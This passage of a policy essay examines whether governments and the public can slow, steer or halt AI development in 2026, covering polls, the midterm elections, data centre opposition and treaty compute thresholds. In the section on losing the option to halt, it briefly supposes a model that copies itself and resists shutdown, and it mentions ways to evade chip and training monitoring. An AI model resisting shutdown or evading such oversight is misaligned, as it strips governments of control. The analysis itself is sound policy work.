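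The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would require or when the countries would negotiate them. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and warn each other about accidents, but had published no limit on what either would build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

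Chip controls preserve the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they make agreement harder by giving China reason to suspect that slowing AI development is meant to hold it back. An article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall somewhere between trading the controls away in deals with China and enforcing them strictly.

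### Does steering cost less than pacing?

A company appears able to move resources into protective work without losing much of its lead. On Gan's figures, it could triple its safety compute by giving up a fifth of its capability research compute. At three and a quarter months per doubling, this would be a one-time loss of about one month. The estimate is rough, but even twice that loss would be much smaller than most estimates of the lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that companies can cheaply publish their safety policies and test whether their models could hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons.

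Some protective work also helps a country compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale for AI companies' security and put the companies at level two or three. A company at level five could withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states. A spy who stole a finished model could wipe out most of a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. A country therefore gains from improving its AI companies' security whether or not its rival does the same, and it doesn't need an agreement first.

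The benefits of other protective work are harder to withhold from rivals. While testing its own defences in September, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. The repair protects American companies and also Chinese ones, which paid nothing for it. Each country may therefore do too little of this work while waiting for the other to do it. But a country that does the work alone still ends up safer, while slowing AI development alone may leave it behind its rivals.

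A company or country that leaves out a capability gives up some advantage to its rivals, and how much depends on the capability. Filtering weapons-related biology out of the training data adds little to the cost of training, and few customers would miss that knowledge. Giving up AI that writes software exploits is harder, because intelligence agencies and cybersecurity defenders both want it.

A company or country that gave up only automated AI research could fall as far behind as one that slowed all AI development, because a rival that kept it might improve every other capability faster. Amodei's list of possible international agreements reflects the difference between giving up this capability and giving up a narrower one. It starts with bans on particular dangerous uses, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself come much later.

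## Does the public want to steer AI, and can it make governments act?

A government that wants to slow or redirect AI needs the support of its own voters, whatever its rivals do. In the United States, most voters already seem to favour slowing down. Rob Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may have no view on which capabilities should be developed first.

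### Speed, uses and capabilities

Gallup, the Pew Research Center, the Future of Life Institute, and Britain's Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes have asked the public quite different questions about AI.

| Pollster | Who and when | What they asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
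| Pew | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% both equally |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe; 5% as fast as possible |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK adults, late 2024 | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product? | 88% important |

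Only the Future of Life Institute asked about a capability, and it campaigns against superintelligence, so a neutral pollster needs to confirm its result. The British question was about stopping the use of a product, which is a matter of access. Gallup asked about speed and didn't mention China. It also found that about four in five Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want their country to be both cautious and ahead, and Gallup didn't make them choose.

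People distinguish between uses of AI. About two-thirds of Pew's respondents thought AI should play at least a small part in developing new medicines, while about three-quarters wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith. None of the four polls covered the order in which capabilities should be developed, such as whether AI that repairs software flaws should come before AI that exploits them. A politician can therefore claim public support for slowing AI down, but would mostly be guessing which capabilities the public wants first.

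People can also use AI and still want its development to slow down. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones.

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply and then levelled off. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025, although AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. Concern varies widely between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

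### How much voters care

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI played a noticeable part. Democrats won both houses of Congress (PBS News, *Voters hand control of Congress to Democrats in sharp rebuke of Trump*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

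AI probably mattered less than these numbers suggest. People asked whether data centres were a major factor can easily say yes, even if they would never have named the subject themselves. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) says that data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters. Republic World's *Voters Punish Donald Trump, Democrats Retake Congress in Historic Midterm Sweep* puts more weight on high prices, the war with Iran and Trump himself. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing.

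Other outlets' exit polls may not be independent confirmation either. The polling firm SSRS ran one survey of tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

Republican voters are a better test of how much the issue affects votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most of them opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they overwhelmingly voted for Republican candidates, even though the Republican president was the industry's best-known supporter.

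### Money in the campaign

The AI industry was divided in its campaigning. Two rival groups, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races through affiliated super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that their advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. Most voters are worried about AI, which gives a group that wants lighter rules an obvious reason to talk about something else.

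Networks backed by OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $27 million on the race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his work on AI rules, according to Mehr News' *انتخابات اخیر آمریکا و آینده هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian report that draws on the Christian Science Monitor. Anthropic's side favoured more regulation. Bores lost his primary, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that across the country, groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

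Companies can have more influence after an election, on details that few voters follow. New York's legislature voted almost unanimously to make AI platforms warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She gave constitutional reasons, which may have been sincere. Earlier in the year she had imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres on her own authority and made it a key part of her re-election campaign. It is apparently easier for a governor to disappoint the public on warning labels than on data centres.

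### A president who can say no

Trump has consistently opposed a slowdown, but his view of rules in general has changed with his audience. In September he said that the only guardrail the country needed was a smart president. After the election he told CBS that he had nothing against guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States a distant second to China, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. Ten days later, in Shenzhen, he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The next day he promised to veto bills that Democrats send him, but invited them to make deals. Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026) mentions health care and immigration, but not AI.

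Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats on at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, it would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, but only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get past a filibuster, but that one able to survive a veto would have to be too weak to be much use.

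Congress has some ways round the veto. It can put AI provisions into a bill that a president badly needs, above all the annual defence bill. The only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes that Congress overrode was of a defence bill, according to Lynn in *Trump Says "I'm Gonna Be Vetoing a Lot of Things"*. In November, members of both parties were trying to attach chip export controls to the next defence bill. The Senate can also reject nominees whose views on AI it dislikes. Congress can question company staff under oath without the president's signature, and the public could learn from these hearings which capabilities companies are working on before a product appears.

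These methods suit measures that already have support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft. They are less suited to deciding what companies build. One proposal that comes close to doing so is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence outright.

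The White House can also influence state legislation, even though it can't veto it. In February it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Defying the president over AI evidently didn't keep Fiefia from winning, though the result doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans liked the bill.

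### What blocking a data centre achieves

Local opposition has stopped far more than Congress has. It blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. More than 500 local jurisdictions had passed moratoriums or bans before the midterms, and voters then approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that about half of these measures were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only changed zoning or required approval.

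Opposition on this scale shows the public can make governments act. ABC News reports that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor support stronger regulation of data centres, and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, came to support a moratorium during his campaign, under pressure from his Republican opponent.

But a ban on a data center limits how much compute a company has in that place, and the company still decides how to use the rest. In Gan's example, a company spends 5% of its compute on safety. If it ends up with 10% less compute than it planned and cuts everything equally, safety keeps its 5% share. If it instead protects the compute for its customers and its next model, it could eliminate safety research and still have to cut another 5% of its planned compute elsewhere.

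The effect on pace is also small. IFP's estimate of the value of extra compute implies that having a tenth less would delay progress by roughly two weeks. A much larger, lasting shortage would slow progress more, but companies can build data centres elsewhere. The Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia.

Developers can also meet most objections to data centres without changing their AI. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes ranchers and environmental groups who worry about water, pollution and farmland. A data centre that uses little water, generates its own power and pays its taxes would meet many of these objections, and could still train a model to write exploits. On 3 December Trump signed a bill, backed by both parties, that addresses a popular complaint about AI while helping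 companies build more of it. It makes new data centres plan to cover the cost of their electricity, but also limits who can sue over projects and makes it harder for courts to stop them, according to *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (Associated Press).

Data centres could still give the public some leverage over the direction of AI development. Companies need permits to build them, and a state could in principle grant permits only to developers that accept outside testing or reserve computing time for defensive work. But Crowley's list after the election was about water, energy, local consent and electricity bills. CBS News found that people who oppose data centres are more likely to believe AI does more harm than good, so some voters probably oppose the centres because they object to AI itself. That objection will mostly affect where companies train AI until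 somebody turns it into a demand about which capabilities they develop.

### Asking people properly

A structured consultation gives people more to consider than a poll, which records what they think before they have heard much about a subject. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to help write rules for a chatbot. On an online platform called Polis, participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements that had broad support across opinion groups into a list of principles.

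About half of the public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics.

The exercise had little effect on policy. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. No government was involved, and the company could have ignored the result. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants voted on the statements without discussing them face to face. Above all, the organisers asked how a chatbot should behave, not which capabilities anyone should build.

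Lay people have decided a question of that kind before. In 1976, soon after the Asilomar conference, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents, mostly without scientific training, who spent about 100 hours hearing from both sides. They recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH's rules with some extra precautions, and the council made this law in February 1977. The board had influence because the experiments were suspended until the council acted on its advice. For a panel on AI to have similar influence, someone with power over developers would need to commit beforehand to act on its answer or explain publicly why not.

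### Should the public set the direction of research?

The case for giving the public a say starts with consent. A doctor may not enrol patients in a risky trial without asking them, even if she expects them to benefit. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, as quoted in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he is even roughly right, a few companies are exposing billions of people to a serious danger they never accepted and can't avoid by not buying the product.

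Taken literally, though, requiring consent would give every person on Earth a veto, which would block any technology. It would also be one-sided, because people who might die of a disease that AI could cure haven't agreed to a delay either. A fair collective decision is a more reasonable standard than individual consent, but it's unclear who should make it. If American voters did, they too would be deciding for everyone else. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing AI in September, with no visible effect on the US or Chinese governments.

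Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, made the classic argument against steering research in 1962. He thought scientists make the most progress when each chooses problems in light of what others have just found, and that no central authority could plan this well. Soviet leaders, for example, ruined their country's genetics research for a generation by backing the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories suited them. A public that voted on which questions to study might do less damage, but it could still deny funding to useful work that sounded frightening or dull.

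As a compromise, the philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed that research priorities should match what representative citizens would choose after learning from experts and hearing one another's needs, while scientists choose the methods. For AI, citizens could decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and which problems deserve public money, and specialists could work out which training runs fit those decisions. The two roles aren't fully separate, since only specialists can estimate the risk.

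Polanyi's argument is also weaker for frontier AI than for the university science he had in mind. An engineer at an AI company works in a direction set by her employer, largely according to what customers and investors will pay for, rather than freely following her curiosity. Public priorities would limit the company's choice of products more than the engineer's freedom to inquire, and societies already limit that choice for drugs, aircraft and power stations. The argument for freedom of research is much stronger against rules on what academics may study or publish, which is a good reason to aim any restrictions at very large training runs that few universities could afford.

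## Are governments losing the ability to choose?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, described a dilemma in controlling technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a city could have banned cars with little disruption in 1900, when few people foresaw the traffic deaths, but by the time people knew about the deaths in 1970, they had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

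In late 2026, governments face both halves of the dilemma with AI. Some of the harm is already visible, since AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. Changing course is also getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But nobody can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, so the dilemma starts again with each one. A government could stop a dangerous capability most easily before the training run that produces it, but that is also when it has the least evidence that the run will produce it.

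Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. For AI, this means asking what governments would need in order to hold back in future, even if they don't want to now.

### The controls a halt would require

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. MIRI favours a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, so he has a reason to stress how quickly the option is disappearing. But a government can see value in keeping the option without wanting a halt, if keeping it requires little sacrifice.

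Barnett judges the option against the controls in a draft treaty he wrote with Scher, Abecassis and one other author. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or undermines the monitoring, and its members would inspect one another. People could still use existing models.

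These limits are strict. The ban would begin at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much as the ban would allow. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because someone with a small hidden cluster could break the training limit only very slowly. An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half speed would need a week to do 10²² operations but two years to do 10²⁴.

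The controls focus on training because it is much easier to police than the use of trained models. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make these controls much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

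| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone finds a way to cheat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; someone releases its weights; a model spreads by itself |
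| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or war breaks out | |

The number of AI chips that governments miss matters more than the percentage. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and governments track 99% of them. The remaining 200,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, if someone could gather them. Smugglers already move chips in large quantities, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile them. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

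Developers could also get around the limits by training models across many small computing sites linked over the internet. Barnett cites a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way. Internet providers could look for the traffic this training produces, but a skilled developer might disguise it.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows how to prove a model has been deleted. Training a large model involves copying its weights to many chips and saving versions along the way. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would therefore have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, including on small clusters. If the model could also copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down, governments might have to consider measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet,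 and even those might fail.

Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. On this definition, a model that automates AI research could end the option before any model could directly cause a catastrophe. Anthropic already describes about a quarter of its AI research as led by Claude.

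Some of the political obstacles would weaken if leaders became frightened enough. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Company influence may be harder to reduce if companies use their own models to persuade the public. Barnett cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-written news site attacking its critics.

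The ratings can make the reversible pathways look safer than they are. According to Barnett's chart, eight of the other fourteen pathways can lead directly to the training of a dangerous model. If China and the United States refused inspections for three years and then agreed to them, any model trained in the meantime would still exist.

Barnett also thinks there may be no warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model can automate the research that leads to a catastrophic model. He concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for inexpensive precautions, such as recording where chips go, but a weaker one for expensive precautions, because an unknown point of no return could be used to justify almost any measure at any time.

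### How fast a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers find ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today. If better methods cut that a thousandfold, to 10²², sixteen chips could produce it in a week, and the draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to report the run. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes

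years = ln(1000) / ln(r)

The answer is 6.3 years at threefold a year and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. Barnett cites both rates, and the difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how long it can wait.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, another of the treaty's authors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects estimates whose margins of error run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and gives a best guess of tenfold. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) finds only about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay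 the same.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data | Small language models, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | 14.7 |
| Gundlach, with better data | The same, roughly adjusted | 2.2-fold | 8.8 |
| The 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2.5 |
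| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to catch up with an existing model falls. Developers can catch up with much less compute by distilling a stronger model. In one early example that Epoch AI gives, the distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed data, which leaves out any gain from better data. The rate of catching up is more relevant to how soon a dangerous capability will spread.

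The data are also thin. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so Scher had to base each trend line on between two and eight models. The rates range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. He got sixtyfold by averaging them with weights he chose himself, while the median is sixteenfold. Readers objected that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable, and that newer models may be better trained for the tests without improving as much at real work. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold. A thousandfold fall would take ten years at the twofold rate and 16 months at the 200-fold rate.

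Some improvements also save much more compute in large models than in small ones. The 2024 study implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2026) could account for less than a hundredfold of this at small scales. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold compared with an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26-fold at thirty times as many operations. A hidden cluster may therefore benefit less from new methods than a large data centre would.

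A threshold on training compute would probably erode more slowly once it was in force. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, so a cap on training would make similar advances harder. A cap would also stop companies from producing stronger models for others to learn from, although existing models would remain. The faster estimates of erosion apply when there is no cap, as is the case while governments are deciding. If a cap does slow erosion, a threshold may erode more during a two-year delay than during its first two years in force.

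### Does steering need the same controls?

Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because all three require them to monitor training. He acknowledges that this is less true of governments that accept less certainty and rely on legal liability or companies' own reports.

He is right about a rule that every developer in the world must follow, but most of the steering discussed so far is less demanding. One hidden cluster can defeat a halt, whereas steering succeeds if a dangerous capability arrives late enough or defenses against it arrive early enough. Suppose a rule binds only the leading companies, and a developer with a hundredth of their compute ignores it. That developer would need 4.2 years to reach the forbidden capability if the compute required falls threefold a year, two years if it falls tenfold, and 1.1 years if it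 falls sixtyfold. Defenders who need about 21 months to repair their software, as Glasswing's patching rate suggests, would have enough time at the two slower rates but not at the fastest.

Lost chips and training over the internet therefore weaken governments' ability to halt AI development much more than their ability to steer it. The same is true of a dangerous model that exists inside one company, since governments could still influence who uses it and what the company builds next. Published weights weaken both abilities, and open-weight developers have tended to match the leaders within a year anyway. Company influence and dependence on AI also weaken both, because a government that can't resist the companies can't stop them or tell them what to build. But governments can subsidise defensive tools, or promise to buy them, without any control over chips.

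Steering AI development requires more monitoring than halting it, in one respect. An inspector who counts operations can confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, but cannot tell whether the model was trained to repair software or to attack it. That requires examining the training data and tasks, which companies guard closely and governments would hesitate to show a rival's inspectors. Much of the research on monitoring chips addresses the easier problem of distinguishing training from ordinary use. A government could therefore keep the ability to halt AI without gaining much ability to steer it.

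### The case against compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that the amount of compute used to train a model is a good measure of its danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate their ability to predict what a model of a given size can do. Her employer had an interest in light regulation, but Scher and colleagues concede part of her argument. They propose such a low limit because, they write, "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels".

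A single threshold could also miss a specialised model of viruses that is dangerous at a scale where a chatbot is harmless. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, dealt with this by setting two reporting thresholds, 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Separate thresholds can steer development somewhat, because they give developers a reason to prefer one kind of model to another. But officials have to know in advance which kinds are dangerous, which would have been hard with Mythos Preview.

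Models can also gain ability after training. If a model performs much better when it computes for longer before answering, a limit on training will miss some of the danger. Barnett replies that this longer computation may still take large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That depends on how much extra computing the dangerous task needs.

The most important objection is that the policy would become more intrusive as methods improve, because regulators would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters to get the same protection. Barnett accepts that the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, inspectors would be visiting universities and small companies, and governments would be restricting what computer scientists may study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge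 that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think this risk is smaller than that of continuing as now.

So a compute threshold is best seen as a temporary measure. It could be very useful for a few years while frontier training still needs enormous data centres, but governments would have to use those years to develop something better.

### Keeping the option open

Barnett recommends that governments locate existing chips, keep chip-making equipment in few countries, develop reliable monitoring, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals. None of these steps would halt AI development, and most would also help a government that only wanted to steer it. The reports would be particularly useful because a government has to know about a dangerous capability before it can respond.

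Some of the recommendations have drawbacks that he says little about. He suggests limiting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing from large cloud providers instead. This keeps chips easy to locate, but it also makes everyone else more dependent on a few already influential companies, which he also lists as a danger. Keeping chip-making equipment away from China may also make the Chinese government less willing to accept inspections.

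Events in 2026 both helped and hindered restraint. In May, the United States cleared sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to ten Chinese firms, then tightened its chip controls six months later. The planned incident channel with Beijing is a small start on exchanging information, and American voters were not demanding faster development. By the end of the year, the technical obstacles to restraint were growing more clearly than the political ones.

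### Could AI give people more choice?

Barnett treats AI progress mainly as reducing governments' control. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, think it might eventually increase it. They start by observing that people have never had much control over the long-term course of history. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas have shaped it more than anyone's plan has. Factory farming, for example, grew out of millions of separate purchases, and many people find it repugnant.

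They argue that someone could take deliberate control of the long-term future if they met three conditions. They would have to foresee which new forces were emerging, care about the distant future, and coordinate well enough to act on what they foresaw. The world as a whole currently falls far short on all three.

AI could help with foresight and coordination, partly by making negotiations take much less human work. If 200 countries each negotiated separately with every other, they would need 19,900 sets of talks, which no diplomatic service could staff. AI delegates could hold them all at once and bring the results back for people to approve. AI could also explain a complicated plan to everyone who has to carry it out, so fewer of them would undermine it by accident.

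If this works, governments might find it easier in ten years than now to agree on which capabilities to build, even though the technology will be more powerful. The essay's optimism is a good reason to develop such tools early, but it is not evidence of how well they would work. Countries also fail to agree for reasons that faster talks won't fix, such as wanting incompatible things or expecting the other side to cheat.

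*The Choice Transition* also warns that control might go to a single government, a dictator or a coalition of AI systems. A small group could use AI to manage a country in detail without relying on officials who might refuse an order. Humanity's future could then be chosen more deliberately than ever before, while almost everyone had less say in it.

AI could also make deliberate control harder for everyone. Today a company can pay its staff well or refuse certain customers and still survive, partly because its rivals can't expand overnight and are run by people with consciences. A rival run by AI might have neither limitation. If companies and states had to be as efficient as possible to survive, they would have little room for any other goal.

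### When states no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons why economies and governments mostly serve people. One is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The other is that these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting does, but that people overlook it because it has always existed.

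The closest precedent is governments that get most of their money from oil rather than taxes, which have tended to be less responsive to their citizens. AI could have a similar effect in many more countries. Suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 dollars from people's wages and spending, and a general strike cuts that income in half. The government loses 40 dollars and has to negotiate. If AI companies' profits supply the 80 dollars and people only 20, the same strike costs the government 10 dollars, and it may decide to wait. If AI also does the work of the police and the army, there are no officers or soldiers who might refuse to break up a protest.

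This threatens people's ability to choose AI capabilities in a different way from the loss of control over chips. In Barnett's scenarios, a government wants to restrain AI but can't, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a government that might be able to restrain AI but have little reason to do it for its citizens' sake. Elections could continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to advise them, write laws and carry them out, in ways that voters could neither follow nor influence.

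Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state and have even less leverage over it. The researchers suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also call for better tools for forecasting and bargaining, much as *The Choice Transition* does. But they expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary, because companies and countries that ignore the limits will gain an advantage. They say that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

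Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are a form of technological determinism. In them, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people will react to AI's expected effects long before they occur, possibly with major conflict. The resulting upheaval might slow AI, redirect it or cause disasters of its own.

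The 2026 campaign against data centres supports this objection, since it took place while AI still did only a small part of the economy's work. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people might notice what is happening and organise to stop it. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The industry did spend heavily on the midterms, but with disappointing results.

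But the data centre campaign doesn't refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the campaign happened while governments still depended on ordinary people for taxes and labour. The paper predicts what will happen once they no longer do. If the paper is right, opposition that could change policy in 2026 might be much less effective once most tax revenue comes from AI, even if just as many people take part.
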